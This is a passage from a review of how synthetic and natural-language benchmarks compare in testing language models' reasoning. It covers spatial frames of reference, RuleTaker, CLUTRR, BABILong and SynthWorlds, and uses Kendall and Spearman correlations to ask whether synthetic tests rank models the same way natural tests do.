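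However, people did even worse. At least three native speakers of each language tried a sample of the questions without taking notes, and they scored 0% on viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the limits of working memory. That is plausible, but the questions could also have been unclear or the scoring too strict, and with so few participants it is hard to tell. The drop in the models' scores is therefore weak evidence that they lack an ability most people have.

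*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) uses people's written descriptions of photographs of real rooms. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 89% of questions correctly when the description used compass directions or other fixed anchors, and 59% when it used the sides of an observer or an object, as in "left" or "in front of". The second group has only 46 questions and a different mix of question types, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. But the gap remains for questions about static positions, where the model got 50 of 56 right in the first group and 12 of 28 in the second.

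One error Jiang and colleagues describe involves a person lying on their back with their head to the north. Seen from above, the person's left hand is to the east. The models tended to answer "west", perhaps because west is on the left of a map.

*Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison, using 1,200 pairs of prompts for image generation. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same arrangement of objects, but one describes it from the camera's viewpoint and the other partly or wholly from the viewpoint of an object in the scene. Averaged over 22 models, 26.5% of images were correct with the camera's viewpoint and 15.4% with the object's. The hardest prompts gave a second object's position and direction from the first object's viewpoint, then placed a third object from the second's viewpoint. GPT-Image-2 got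 13% of these right, compared with 56% when the same scenes were described from the camera's viewpoint. Poor drawing can also cause errors, but it should affect both prompts in a pair, so the gap is mainly due to the change of viewpoint.

### RoomSpace: a kitchen seen from the door

Li, Hogg and Cohn, who corrected the faulty sentences in StepGame, also built a benchmark with more realistic scenes. In *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024), they objected to the exact angles and distances in bAbI and StepGame. They also found SPARTUN's descriptions hard to follow, because the facts come in a random order and the objects have names like "medium orange apple number two".

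The RoomSpace benchmark consists of text descriptions of furnished rooms from a 3D simulator. Some stories use compass directions. Others place the reader at the door in the southern wall, looking in, and use "left", "right", "in front of" and "behind". This establishes whose viewpoint applies, which is never necessary in StepGame.

It does not settle what "in front of" means. In the paper's main example, the counter top is in the north-west of a kitchen and the dining table is in the center. A person at the southern door would see the counter top beyond the table. By the usual English convention, the counter top is behind the table, but the story places it in front. The story is in English but follows the convention that Lee and colleagues describe for Hausa.

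The difference affects the answers. The fridge is in the north-east and a shelving unit is in the south-west. Asked whether the fridge could be behind the shelving unit, most English speakers at that door would answer "yes", but the answer key has "no". A careful reader could infer the convention from the sentence about the counter top, but some versions of the test omit it and give only each object's place in the room, such as "north-east". In those versions, accuracy fell when the questions switched from compass directions to the view from the door. Li and colleagues thought the mixture of views made the questions harder to understand. Some of the "errors" may instead have been correct answers in ordinary English.

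RoomSpace is thus more realistic than StepGame mainly in its scenes. Its sentences still come from templates, and its answer key depends on a fixed meaning for each direction word.

### Pronouns, distance and the use of objects

Pronouns can be just as ambiguous as direction words. Under bAbI's simplest rule, a pronoun refers to the person mentioned last. That rule would fail on Winograd's famous example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" are the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" are the demonstrators. The nouns are in the same order in both versions, so the rule gives "the demonstrators" each time and is right only for the second. To tell who "they" are, a reader has to know something about why officials refuse permits.

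Words such as "mine" and "this one" depend on who is speaking. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked people and seven models to choose what a character in a scene would say. People chose correctly between "mine" and "yours" 93% of the time, and between "this one" and "that one" 83% of the time. The best models scored 86% and 70%. Because people disagreed with the answer key on about one in six of the "this one" and "that one" questions, benchmark writers can't assume that every answer that differs from the key is a failure of reasoning.

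"Near" has no fixed threshold in ordinary language, so a generator has to invent one. In RoomSpace's simpler setting, two objects are close if they are at most half the room's width apart. Two chairs 2.2 metres apart are far from each other in a room four metres wide but close in a room five metres wide. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) avoids a threshold by showing two pictures with a caption such as "scissors close to the door", and the correct picture is the one where the scissors are closer. This makes the answer clear, but it replaces the vague word with a precise comparison.

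Other meanings depend on how people use an object. The left arm of a chair is on the left of someone sitting in it, but the left door of a wardrobe is on the left of someone standing in front of it. A generator that stores only an object's position and the direction it faces will get one of these wrong. Similarly, "in front of the desk" could mean the side where its owner works or the side where visitors sit.

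### What a fair answer key would accept

Even if every word is clear, a question can have several defensible answers because the story leaves something out. If a chair and a table are both to the left of a sofa, the chair could be on either side of the table. RoomSpace uses a program that accepts a model's answer if it can find an arrangement of the objects that fits both the story and the answer. Jiang and colleagues deliberately omit necessary facts from some of their generated scenes, and the model has to recognize that it can't determine the relation. This test is stricter, because a model that answers "left" when other relations are also possible would pass RoomSpace's check but fail this one.

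When words are ambiguous, an answer key can accept any valid reading, as FoREST's does. This is fair to a model that chooses an unusual but legitimate viewpoint, but it makes the test easy to pass by accident. For an object with its own front, the two readings give different answers in 12 of the 16 combinations of direction and orientation. A random guess among the four options is right half the time in those 12 combinations and a quarter of the time in the other four. That averages about 44%, compared with 25% when only one answer is correct. Copying the direction word scores 100%.

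One remedy would be to ask two questions about the same sentence and accept the answers only if a single reading fits both. For the cat and the dog that faces the camera, the accepted answers would be "right" from the camera's viewpoint and "left" from the dog's, or the reverse. A model that copies the word from the sentence would answer "right" both times and fail. A random guesser would pass 12.5% of the time, on two of the 16 possible pairs of answers.

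Researchers can also measure which reading a model prefers without marking either as wrong. For questions that named no viewpoint, Lee and colleagues calculated how well the answers fitted each frame of reference. Such a measurement can show that a model follows English conventions in Hausa, which a score that accepts any reading would not reveal.

In a conversation, the best response to an ambiguous sentence may be a question. SHRDLU asked about "on top of", and a robot that can't tell which cup to pick up could ask too. But people would soon tire of a robot that asked every time. *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) aims for models that can handle ambiguous directions without making the user name a viewpoint.

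A test that rewards clarifying questions therefore has to penalize unnecessary ones. FoREST would suit such a test, because most of its ambiguous sentences have clear counterparts for which asking would be a mistake. Asking is also pointless when both readings give the same answer, such as when the cat is in front of a dog that faces the camera.

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and asking first loses 0.2. If the two readings are equally likely, an immediate answer earns 0.5 points on average and asking earns 0.8, so the model should ask. If 85% of speakers would mean the camera's right, an immediate answer based on that reading earns 0.85 on average, so the model should answer without asking. Scoring models this way requires data on how often people intend each reading, which a generator can't compute from its own record of the scene.

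## Keeping the reasoning fixed and changing the text

Ordinary writing differs from a generated story in more ways than ambiguity. To measure the effect of the text as a whole, a researcher can take a problem with a known answer, write it two ways, and give both versions to the same model. Both versions require the same reasoning, so any clear difference between the scores must come from the text.

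Comparing two unrelated benchmarks can't isolate the effect of wording. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of bAbI's two-fact questions and 70% of HotpotQA's. HotpotQA has more varied wording, but it also has longer passages and requires other kinds of inference, and the model may remember some of the answers from training. The first three differences probably lower the HotpotQA score, while any remembered answers raise it. The 25-point gap is the net result, so we can't tell from it how much the wording contributed.

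A matched test works only if the new text poses the same problem as the old one. If whoever rewrites a story leaves out a fact or uses an ambiguous word, the answer key may no longer fit, and a model that reads the new text correctly can be marked wrong.

### Rules in other people's words

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, generated a set of small logic puzzles usually known as RuleTaker. In one puzzle, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green. The model has to decide whether Bob is green, which is true and takes two steps to prove. Any statement that doesn't follow from the puzzle counts as false. After training on tens of thousands of these puzzles, RoBERTa got 99% of new ones right.

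Crowd workers then rewrote puzzles of the same type in their own words. The facts that Alan is blue, rough and young might become "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." A program checked that each paraphrase still mentioned every attribute and added no others. The resulting set, ParaRules, has 40,000 questions. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent.

| Steps needed | Generated wording | Paraphrases, trained on generated wording only | Paraphrases, trained on both |
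|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 85.8 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 98.4 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 98.4 | 48.6 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 26.6 | 96.7 |
| 4 | 99.2 | 25.4 | 90.1 |

Without training on paraphrases, RoBERTa scored 67% overall on the paraphrased set. This set doesn't perfectly match the generated one, because the two contain different puzzles and only the generated set has negation. But the score dropped even on questions that need only a single stated fact and no rule.

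Scores of about 25% on true/false questions are well below the 50% that guessing would give. This is probably because a model that misses one step in a proof finds no proof and answers "false", while most of the questions that need several steps have the answer "true". Clark and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model trained only on looking up stated facts. So even with no loss of reasoning ability, a model that misreads a few sentences will produce the steep fall in the middle column, because a longer proof has more sentences to misread.

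The last column supports that reading. After training on paraphrases, RoBERTa scored 98.8% overall on test paraphrases it had not seen. However, the task may have been easier than it looks. The program that checked the workers' text presumably looked for the attribute words, so "blue" still appears wherever the original puzzle had it. A model can do well by picking out those words and ignoring the rest of the sentence. This wouldn't work if writers were free to use other words, such as "miserable" to describe Alan.

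Some paraphrases also changed the problem. "Alan often feels rather blue" means that he is sad, so a rule about the colour of his skin shouldn't apply. Another paraphrase gives Charlie "green teeth and rough skin", and the answer key counts him as a green person, though most readers would not. Some of RoBERTa's mistakes before the extra training may therefore have been reasonable answers, and the training may have taught it to ignore these changes in meaning.

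New vocabulary lowered accuracy less than new phrasing did. Clark and colleagues tested their models on rules about birds and electrical circuits, written in plain "if... then" sentences but with words that weren't in the training puzzles. The model trained on the deepest reasoning got at least 97% on both versions of the bird problem. On the circuits it scored between 77% and 98%, and the researchers traced the lowest score mainly to a type of question that was rare in the training data. In another experiment, they replaced each word with a fixed random substitute and trained RoBERTa on the resulting texts. It reached 83%, compared with 99% in English, so the model's knowledge of English helped it even on puzzles that are supposed not to require it.

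Paying people to write paraphrases is expensive. *AbductionRules* (2022) describes a cheaper alternative, PARARULE Plus, in which the generator rephrases each rule using a choice of templates. The resulting dataset is large, but its wording is less varied than that of the human paraphrases.

### Family relations told as stories

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) used text written by people from the start. Its generator builds a family, chooses two members to ask about, and picks a chain of facts that implies how they are related. Crowd workers turned chains of up to three facts into short stories and were told not to mention the relation being asked about. In one example, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and then phones his brother Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. To say how Brett and Jim are related, a reader has to work out that Brett is also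 Boyd's father and therefore Jim's grandfather. The researchers collected 6,016 of these paraphrases, which a program joins to make longer stories.

They also repeated some experiments with simple bAbI-style sentences in place of the workers' text. The next table shows the percent accuracy for each kind of text, averaged over twelve combinations of training and test data. Most of the stories contained facts that the question didn't require.

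| Model | Workers' stories | bAbI-style sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 47 | 83 |
| MAC, which goes over the story several times | 53 | 84 |
| BERT | 23 | 58 |
| BERT with an added LSTM | 43 | 60 |
| Graph network, given the facts directly | 82 | 82 |

The graph network is a useful control. It receives the family relations as data rather than as text, so its score should be the same in both columns, and it is. The other models lost between 17 and 36 points. BERT scored low partly because the researchers kept its weights fixed and trained only the layers they had added.

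The drop may be due to unfamiliar sentences rather than natural wording as such. The workers' stories in the test differed from those in training, while bAbI-style sentences hardly vary at all. When Sinha and colleagues used a smaller set of paraphrases, the same ones for training and testing, the models that read text performed nearly as well as the graph network, so they could apparently handle human sentences they had seen in training.

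Faulty stories may account for more of the drop. Yang and colleagues tested a system that combines GPT-3 with a logic program on the original CLUTRR data and on data from a corrected version of the generator. On stories without extra facts, its accuracy was 68.5% with the original data and 97% with the corrected data. They attributed the low original scores to errors in the workers' text and to generated families that violate common sense. The gap between 68.5% and a near-perfect score on plain sentences would therefore mostly reflect mistakes in the data, rather than the difficulty of natural language.

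People find the stories demanding too. Crowd workers, who spent under a minute and a half per puzzle on average, correctly answered 85% of puzzles with two facts and 41% of those with six. Trained volunteers with unlimited time and a pen and paper got every answer right. Both groups read only the story version, so their results don't show how much of the effort went into understanding the wording.

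These experiments tested models from 2019 and 2020, which needed thousands of training examples to learn a new style of sentence. In 2023, GPT-3 handled the corrected CLUTRR stories after seeing a few sample translations, and current models are far better at reading comprehension than GPT-3. A 30-point gap from rewording alone would be surprising today, at least for stories this short.

### The same facts inside a book

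BABILong lengthens bAbI stories without changing their sentences. Kuratov and colleagues inserted sentences from old books, in their original order, between the sentences of a bAbI story until the text reached the desired length. The question and answer stay the same, so a researcher can test the same task at lengths from a few lines to millions of tokens.

In 2024, placing a story's facts inside a book made a large difference to models' accuracy. Kuratov and colleagues counted 85% as satisfactory. On questions that need one fact, most models reached this level with texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, GPT-4 with up to 16,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with up to 64,000, roughly the length of *The Great Gatsby*. On questions that need two facts, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were satisfactory when given the story alone, but no model was satisfactory when the facts were inside a book.

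The longer text also adds the task of finding the facts. A reader can see all the facts in a ten-line story at once, but in a long book the reader has to search for them, and may not know what to look for until part of the reasoning is done. Kuratov and colleagues saw this when they gave the models a search tool that retrieves sentences similar to the question. For "Where is the milk?", the tool could find the sentence in which Mary gets the milk but miss the one in which she travels to the hallway, which doesn't mention milk. With this tool, accuracy was around 60% on one-fact questions and worse than random guessing on questions with two or three facts.

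BABILong is less natural than its length suggests. The researchers point out that bAbI's sentences are short and alike, which helps a model tell them apart from the book. "Mary travelled to the office" is fairly conspicuous in a nineteenth-century novel. A model can answer the question without understanding anything in the novel, and the correct answer stays the same even if the novel has its own Mary who goes somewhere. A high score therefore shows that a model can find and combine plain sentences among natural ones, which is a narrower skill than reading a long book.

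Other papers vary this method. *PERK* (2025) hides the facts in web pages newer than the model's training data, so the model can't have seen the background text. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) adapts bAbI to long texts in several languages.

Stanford AIMS Lab lists Kuratov and colleagues' benchmark as saturated, but *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (June 2026) describes the benchmark's three-fact task as unsaturated even among frontier models. Both could be right, since the Stanford label covers the benchmark as a whole and models can do worse on one hard task than on the rest.

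Models also no longer have to take in the whole text at once. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad range of tasks, including 550 BABILong questions with texts of up to a million tokens. The models worked as agents that could issue commands to read stored text, and the researchers regularly condensed the record of the models' earlier steps. Across the tests, the models lost little or no accuracy when they kept only a short text in view. This way of working removes much of BABILong's original difficulty, because an agent that searches a file for "milk" and then for "Mary" gets back something close to the ten-line story.

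### Real names and invented names

Real articles differ from generated stories in wording and length, and also in being about people and places that a model may already know. *SynthWorlds* measures the effect of this knowledge by stating the same facts about real entities and about invented ones.

The *SynthWorlds* generator takes a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and renames everything in it consistently. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A language model writes articles from the renamed facts, and a second version of each article restores the real names but is otherwise identical. *SynthWorlds* is a mixed case because a language model wrote the prose and the questions, but the facts and answers come from the database.

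One of the 1,200 pairs of questions asks who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. The answer is George Vancouver. In the invented world, the question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, and the answer is Altheon Metronis. If *P*<sub>R</sub> is a model's score with real names and *P*<sub>S</sub> its score with invented ones, the knowledge advantage is

KA = *P*<sub>R</sub> − *P*<sub>S</sub>.

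The scores are F1 scores, which here measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. The test covered six models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking. Without any documents, they scored about 20 with real names and close to zero with invented names. All of this 20-point advantage must come from memory, because a question about where the invented Derek Veylan was born can't be answered without the documents.

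When the models received ten documents that included all the necessary ones, the advantage disappeared, and in some cases they did better with the invented names. *SynthWorlds* suggests that what a model remembers about a real person can distract it from what the documents state. Unfamiliar names don't seem to make a problem harder as long as the documents contain the facts, so a low score on a test like PhantomWiki is unlikely to be due to its invented characters.

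When the models had to find the documents with a single search before answering, the advantage grew by 4 points for GPT-5-mini and by about 1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they could alternate between searching and reasoning, it shrank by 5 and 10 points respectively. The search tool, which itself relied on a language model, found the right documents less often in the invented world, and this seems to have caused most of the remaining advantage.

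A second task shows how prior knowledge can help even when a model can read the articles. The models had to get from one article to another by clicking on links. With only the links in view, GPT-5-mini succeeded about 30 percentage points more often in the real world than in the invented one. Access to the articles' text narrowed the gap by 9 points. In one case, a model trying to reach the Brussels article chose the page on Ghent because Ghent is in Belgium, a fact that was not on any page it had visited. Someone planning to use a model on a company's private documents, where such knowledge is useless, might learn more from its score in the invented world.

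The same problem inflates scores on natural benchmarks. MuSiQue's two- to four-hop questions about Wikipedia were meant to be unanswerable without the documents, but according to *SynthWorlds*, Llama 3.3 70B now gets an F1 score of over 26 on them without any documents. A model can therefore score higher on natural text than on generated text without reading or reasoning any better. For this reason, *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), which studies agents trained in fictional worlds, tests them on both versions of *SynthWorlds*.

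### Handing the reasoning to a logic program

Researchers can also hold the reasoning fixed in the system that takes the test, rather than in the test itself. Yang and colleagues did this by combining GPT-3 with a logic program. GPT-3 only turns sentences such as "Max journeyed to the bathroom" into formal facts such as `go(Max, bathroom)`. The logic program adds general rules, for example that things stay as they are unless an action changes them.

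If the rules are right, a wrong answer can come only from a bad translation or a bad question. For several tests, the researchers checked by hand the answers that disagreed with the answer key. They used two versions of GPT-3, so the rows of this table are not strictly comparable.

| Test | Source of the sentences | Questions | Translation errors | Faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | Templates | about 20,000 | 0 | 2 |
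| StepGame | Templates based on workers' descriptions | 1,000 | 1 | 107 |
| CLUTRR, corrected version | Workers' stories | 400 | 21 | 16 |

On the first two tests, the benchmark's answers were wrong far more often than the system's. In StepGame, the faulty templates described earlier had evidently made the answer key wrong for about one question in nine. These errors also distorted the comparison with other systems. A BERT model trained on StepGame beat GPT-3 with the logic program on the shortest stories because, as Yang and colleagues explain, it had learned to reproduce the answer key's errors.

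The method also correctly answered every question the researchers tried from gSCAN, a test in which an agent on a grid has to carry out commands such as "pull a yellow small cylinder hesitantly". GPT-3 only had to translate the command, since the grid was already available as data. The questions covered all eight parts of gSCAN. One part combines familiar elements in a way that the training data never does, and three earlier systems scored practically zero on it.

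Reading was evidently the easy part of these tests for GPT-3, which is consistent with how rarely it misread single StepGame sentences. But when a smaller version of GPT-3 translated the text for the same logic program, accuracy on one-link StepGame stories was only 45%. That model's wrong answers on StepGame could easily come from misreading, although the benchmark's plain sentences are meant to prevent this.

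GPT-3 also had help that a reader of ordinary text doesn't get. For some bAbI tasks, the instructions said that the only possible actions were picking up, dropping and going. For StepGame, GPT-3 did not learn the clock positions from sample translations, so the researchers had to explain what each hour meant. People also wrote the logical rules, but *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs* (2023) used language models for that step as well.

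### Where translation breaks down

On CLUTRR, GPT-3 mistranslated about one story in 19, compared with one in 1,000 on StepGame. The same system scored 100% on a simpler and cleaner variant of CLUTRR. The logic program was equally reliable on both, so the difference is due to the sentences.

In one of the errors, GPT-3 made one child the mother of another. The worker's story said that "Watt and Celestine asked their mother" whether they could play in the pool, which implies that the two are siblings but doesn't name their mother. GPT-3 needed two names for its "mother" relation and used the two it had. Human writers can leave a person unnamed like this, but a template such as "[person] is the mother of [person]" always supplies both names, so this error can't occur.

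CLUTRR's stories are still fairly close to templates, because each worker was given a list of family relations and had to mention all of them. A harder test would not start from such a list. *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) moves in this direction with reasoning problems in natural English, paired with reference translations into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for words such as "all", "some" and "not". Researchers can use these translations to check what a system understood separately from what it concluded.

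A faithful translation of text like this may not be enough to answer questions about it. Suppose a passage states that every doctor at a clinic has a parking permit and that Harkness is a surgeon there. Most readers would conclude that Harkness has a permit. A translator that sticks to the text produces one rule about doctors and one fact about a surgeon, and the logic program gets the question wrong because it has no rule that surgeons are doctors.

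The translator can avoid this by adding that surgeons are doctors. But identifying which unstated facts the problem needs requires working out roughly how the argument will go. The translator may also add too much. If it turns Charlie's green teeth into `green(Charlie)`, it will match the answer key in ParaRules, but it will also wrongly make the same inference from a dental record.

Researchers still need to make this judgement with better models. Even on plain sentences, those models' translations are not perfect, as GPT-5.1's errors on DecompSR's longest stories showed. In those stories, a researcher can at least find the sentence the model mistranslated. With Harkness, no sentence states the missing fact, and whether its absence counts as a failure of reading or of reasoning depends on how the two are defined.

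## Do synthetic and natural tests rank models alike?

A synthetic test whose scores are much too high can still help someone choose between models or training methods, as long as it ranks them the same way a natural test would.

### Counting the pairs that keep their order

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, defined the concurrence of two benchmarks, *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub>, as a correlation:

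CONCUR(*B*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub>; *A*, EVAL) = CORR(*P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub>).

Here *A* is a set of models or training methods, and EVAL is the scoring rule. *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the scores that a randomly chosen member of *A* gets on the two benchmarks. The level of agreement between two benchmarks depends on *A*, so they may rank one group of models alike and another group quite differently.

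For CORR, researchers often use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). τ is the number of pairs of models that both tests rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The following example uses four imaginary models.

| Model | Synthetic test | Natural test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 92 | 70 |
| Q | 84 | 58 |
| R | 75 | 63 |
| S | 61 | 41 |

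Every score drops by at least 12 points, but that doesn't affect τ. The four models make six pairs. Five keep their order and one, Q and R, reverses, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Random orderings would average a τ of 0.

Spearman's rank correlation, the other common choice, compares each model's position in the two rankings. For the same four models, it is 0.8. A Kendall correlation of 0.8 therefore usually means closer agreement than a Spearman correlation of 0.8, and the studies below don't all use the same measure.

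Neither measure works unless the scores are spread out. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and two models would get 99% and 98% right in the long run. If their errors are independent, the better model will score higher only about 61% of the time, with a tie 21% of the time and the worse model ahead the other 18%. With long-run scores of 85% and 70%, the better model will score higher more than 99% of the time. The same problem occurs near the bottom of the scale, where models differ mainly in how lucky their guesses are. Even a well-designed test can't reliably rank models in the same order as another test if nearly all of them get full marks or nearly all of them guess.

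### Twenty training methods and 32 benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared 20 methods of building a question-answering system, all published between 2016 and 2020. Ten train a model from scratch, and the other ten start from a pretrained model such as BERT or RoBERTa. They trained and tested every method separately on each of 32 benchmarks under six training settings, for a total of 3,840 experiments. Because they were comparing methods rather than finished models, they trained RoBERTa on bAbI's own training questions before testing it on bAbI.

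As a rough guideline, they treated a τ above 0.8 as high. They compared mainly against SQuAD, a natural benchmark with about 88,000 training questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. They reported every figure in this table except the last, which is calculated from their published scores.

| Benchmark | Passages | Questions | τ with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAMR | Wikipedia | crowd workers | 0.94 |
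| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | crowd workers | 0.92 |
| Children's Book Test (names) | children's books | a program blanks out a name | 0.88 |
| NewsQA | news articles | crowd workers | 0.87 |
| LAMBADA | novels | a program blanks out a word | 0.85 |
| NaturalQuestions | Wikipedia | search logs | 0.84 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | crowd workers | 0.77 |
| bAbI, two-fact questions | a program | a program | about 0 |

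The natural benchmarks mostly ranked the methods similarly, although they differ in their sources and in the skills they emphasize. The lowest correlation among them was 0.69, between DROP, which is about quantities, and NaturalQuestions. HotpotQA ranked the methods almost exactly as SQuAD did, even though HotpotQA's questions are meant to need several facts and most SQuAD questions need only one passage and no chain of facts. Two tests can therefore rank models alike without measuring the same skill, because a method that reads better in general will do better on both.

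The Children's Book Test and LAMBADA show that program-generated questions don't necessarily distort a ranking, at least when people wrote the passages. ReCoRD, another fill-in-the-blank test, reached only 0.79 because its makers had removed every question that a strong method of the time could answer. On the remaining questions, methods without pretraining all scored between 29% and 39%, and their ranking bore little resemblance to their ranking on SQuAD.

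Liu and colleagues could use only the 11 bAbI tasks whose answers can be copied from the story, and these tasks ranked methods differently from the natural benchmarks. With 900 training questions, methods often scored either close to 100% or close to chance. On questions that need one fact, 18 of the 20 methods answered every question correctly. The exceptions were two versions of SpanBERT, which scored 57% and 61% although they ranked fifth and second on SQuAD. On two-fact questions, an older method called BiDAF++ scored 100% and the large version of RoBERTa scored 39%, whereas on SQuAD they scored 69% and 87%. With 9,000 training questions, both reached 100%, as did most other methods.

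RoBERTa could evidently learn to chain two facts, so it scored 39% because it needed more than 900 examples under these training settings. The ranking on the small bAbI set may mostly reflect how quickly each method adapts to this unusual kind of text. But a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation, because when Liu and colleagues cut SQuAD's training data to 1,000 questions, the ranking still correlated with the full-set ranking (τ = 0.77). However, they kept SQuAD's roughly 10,000 test questions, while the small bAbI sets had only 100 each.

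### Random words and a list of facts

Liu and colleagues found a synthetic benchmark that did not rank models the way natural ones do, so they tried to build one that did. Their first attempt, FuzzySyntheticQA, has passages of 150 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 68,000. To write a question, a program picks a word as the answer and copies up to ten of the words around it, leaving a blank for the answer. It then replaces some of the copied words with related ones, drops others and shuffles the rest slightly.

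One passage includes the words "Pilgrims chop Prosser draftsmanship 203", and the answer is "chop". The question apparently replaces "draftsmanship" with "airmanship" and "203" with "286". The system only has to find the part of the passage that roughly matches the question, which doesn't require reading comprehension.

The second test, WikidataSyntheticQA, uses facts from Wikidata, the public database behind SynthWorlds. Each passage lists 50 facts with minimal grammar, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". The program writes a question by blanking out one part of a fact and rewording the rest. It may use an alternative name from the database, reverse the relation ("employer" becomes "employee"), or replace a person or thing with its category. For example, the answer to "Human [blank] The River City" is "birthplace", because Mae Jemison is a human and Decatur is also known as the River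 City.

The next table gives each test's τ with SQuAD, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Ten methods without pretraining | Ten pretrained methods | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzySyntheticQA | 0.78 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| WikidataSyntheticQA | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

FuzzySyntheticQA, whose passages are strings of random words, ranked the older methods nearly as SQuAD did. Those methods presumably differed on SQuAD largely in how well they matched a question to similar words in the passage, which is all that FuzzySyntheticQA requires. The two rankings of the pretrained methods did not agree. Four of the ten pretrained methods learned nothing from FuzzySyntheticQA, scoring between 0.4% and 0.7% when picking one of 150 words at random would score 0.67%. Liu and colleagues also tried the same kind of question on real Wikipedia passages, but τ with SQuAD across all twenty methods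 was still only −0.19.

WikidataSyntheticQA ranked the methods in both groups much as natural tests do. Liu and colleagues suggest that pretrained methods are better at handling categories and reversed relations, a skill that also helps on natural text. The varied wording was essential, because when they removed the alternative names, every method scored nearly 100% and the test could no longer rank them.

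This result is a problem for benchmarks like bAbI, which deliberately limit vocabulary and outside knowledge, because models differ on natural text in large part by how well they handle both. Simplifying the language makes failures more informative about reasoning, but it also makes the ranking less relevant to performance on ordinary writing. WikidataSyntheticQA also agreed with SQuAD without testing much reasoning, since each question concerns one fact in the list. It shows that a program can write a test that ranks methods the way SQuAD does, but not that a test of long reasoning chains would do the same.

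### Turning sentences into commands

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) applied the same measure to tests of whether a model can handle familiar words in new combinations. The model has to translate a sentence into a formal command or query. SCAN and COGS are synthetic. In SCAN, the correct translation of "turn left after jump twice" is two jumps followed by a left turn. In COGS, the model translates English sentences into logical formulas. GeoQuery and Spider contain questions written by people, which the model turns into database queries.

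Each of these datasets can be split into training and test data in several ways. One split has short examples for training and long ones for testing, and another reserves certain sentence patterns for the test. Sun and colleagues used 18 splits to rank six methods. The average τ between rankings was 0.54 for pairs of natural splits, 0.22 for pairs of synthetic splits, and 0.19 for pairs with one of each.

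None of these averages is high, but the results were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points, the rankings from a single split had an average τ of only 0.76 with one another. Two different splits were unlikely to agree better than that, so Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold for high agreement to 0.7. Ten of the 153 pairs of splits met it. With only six methods, swapping two adjacent methods in a ranking changes τ by 0.13.

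The gap between synthetic and natural data may also largely reflect how SCAN differs from the other datasets. Eight of the ten synthetic splits come from SCAN, so 44 of the 45 synthetic pairs and 64 of the 80 mixed pairs include it. COGS, the other synthetic dataset, had the highest average agreement with the other datasets, at 0.36. Sun and colleagues also compared the four datasets on one kind of split, which trains models on short examples and tests them on long ones.

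| | COGS | GeoQuery | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| COGS | | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| GeoQuery | | | 0.23 |

Here the model ranking on synthetic COGS agreed with the rankings on both natural datasets at least as well as those two agreed with each other. SCAN's ranking did not match any of the others, perhaps because its tiny language and sequences of actions have little in common with database queries or logical formulas.

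Sun and colleagues considered whether very high or very low scores had caused the disagreement. They found no relation between the average score on two splits and how well the splits agreed (a correlation of 0.026). However, averages can hide extreme scores, which weakens this evidence. On the SCAN split that tests new uses of "jump", the average score was 16%, but the pretrained model T5 scored 95% and the other five methods scored 0.4% or less, so the order of those five was close to meaningless.

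Tiny differences in score can produce high agreement as well. One SCAN split and one Spider split were among the ten best pairs, with a τ of 0.76, but five of the six methods scored between 0% and 1.1% on that SCAN split. With 80 mixed pairs, a few are also likely to agree well by luck.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues kept the sentence structure but replaced certain words with made-up strings. The pretrained models lost a lot of accuracy and the others lost little. The rank correlation (τ) between the original and altered versions was 0.54 to 0.69 for GeoQuery and less than 0.3 for SCAN, so changing the vocabulary alone can reorder the models. A generator that invents words to keep out prior knowledge may therefore produce a different ranking, whether or not its problems are realistic.

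### Needles in long texts

Developers of models for long texts rely heavily on synthetic tests, so it matters to them whether the rankings carry over to realistic tasks. In the usual test, called needle in a haystack, the model must retrieve one statement hidden among unrelated essays. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared such tests with more realistic tasks, including answering questions about novels, summarizing legal documents and citing sources. The study tested 35 models on texts of 128,000 tokens and compared their rankings using Spearman's correlation.

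On the longest texts, no synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks. A few of these results show what went wrong with the original needle test.

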